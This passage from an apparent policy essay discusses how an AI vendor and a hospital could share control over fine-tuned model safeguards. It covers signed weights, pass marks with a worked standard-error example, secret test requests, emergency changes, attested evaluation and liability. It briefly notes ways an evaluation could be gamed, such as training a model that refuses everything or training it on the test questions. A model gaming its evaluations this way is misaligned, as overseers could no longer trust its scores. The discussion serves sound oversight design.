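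Besides outside audits, Chae and colleagues suggest badges for verified models and signed model cards, so that safety information stays attached to the model it describes. All of these would be voluntary. In a compulsory version, the evaluator could put the same questions to the old and new models after each fine-tune. If the new model passes, the evaluator signs its fingerprint, and the hospital's machine loads only weights with that signature. A customer with an ordinary open-weight model could run it on another machine, so the requirement could be technically enforced only for encrypted weights.

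The parties should agree on the pass mark before training starts, and it has to allow for chance. Suppose the old model answers 5% of harmful requests and the new one 8%. With 200 test requests, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is

√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points, so a three-point rise could easily be luck. With 1,000 requests the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the same rise is hard to dismiss.

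The evaluator should also test the model on the hospital's dosage questions, or the hospital could pass by training a model that refuses everything. It should keep some of the harmful requests secret so that nobody can train the model on them. An evaluator that the hospital chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the two sides would do better to choose one jointly and share the bill.

### Delay, secrets and blame

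A hospital that retrains its model every week can't wait a month for each approval. The contract could let either side tighten a safeguard immediately, with the change lapsing after two weeks unless the other agrees, but require both to agree before loosening one. Tightening can also do harm, for example if a pharmacist needs to look up a dose at 3 a.m., so the contract could list clinical questions that an emergency change must not block. The two sides could also approve kinds of change in advance, which the US Food and Drug Administration already allows for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and if the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

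An auditor or evaluator is also one more organisation that might leak secrets. A fine-tuned model can repeat pieces of its training data, which for a hospital may include patient records. In principle, the evaluator could run its tests inside an attested machine that releases only the scores, which would hide the model's answers from the evaluator and the secret questions from the hospital. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues more generally that encryption and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. That is plausible, but the evaluator couldn't read the answers, so it would have to trust an automatic judge to score them, and different judges can give very different results.

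Vendors worry about being blamed for changes their customers make. If a hospital trains a model to stop sending doubtful cases to a doctor, and a child gets the wrong dose, journalists will probably name the vendor. Vendors already try to place responsibility elsewhere. OpenAI makes Daybreak customers responsible for staying within their approved use, and Anthropic requires a named company officer to sign off on any security service a customer builds for its own clients.

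Shared control gives vendors a signed record of which weights, filter and settings were running at the time of an incident and who had approved them. But the record can also count against a vendor, because one that approved the hospital's change can't easily deny involvement later. Some vendors may therefore prefer to control everything or nothing. The contract could limit what each approval means, making the vendor responsible for refusals about weapons and the hospital responsible for doses. That contract wouldn't bind the child's family, so the vendor would also want the hospital to promise to cover the vendor's losses.
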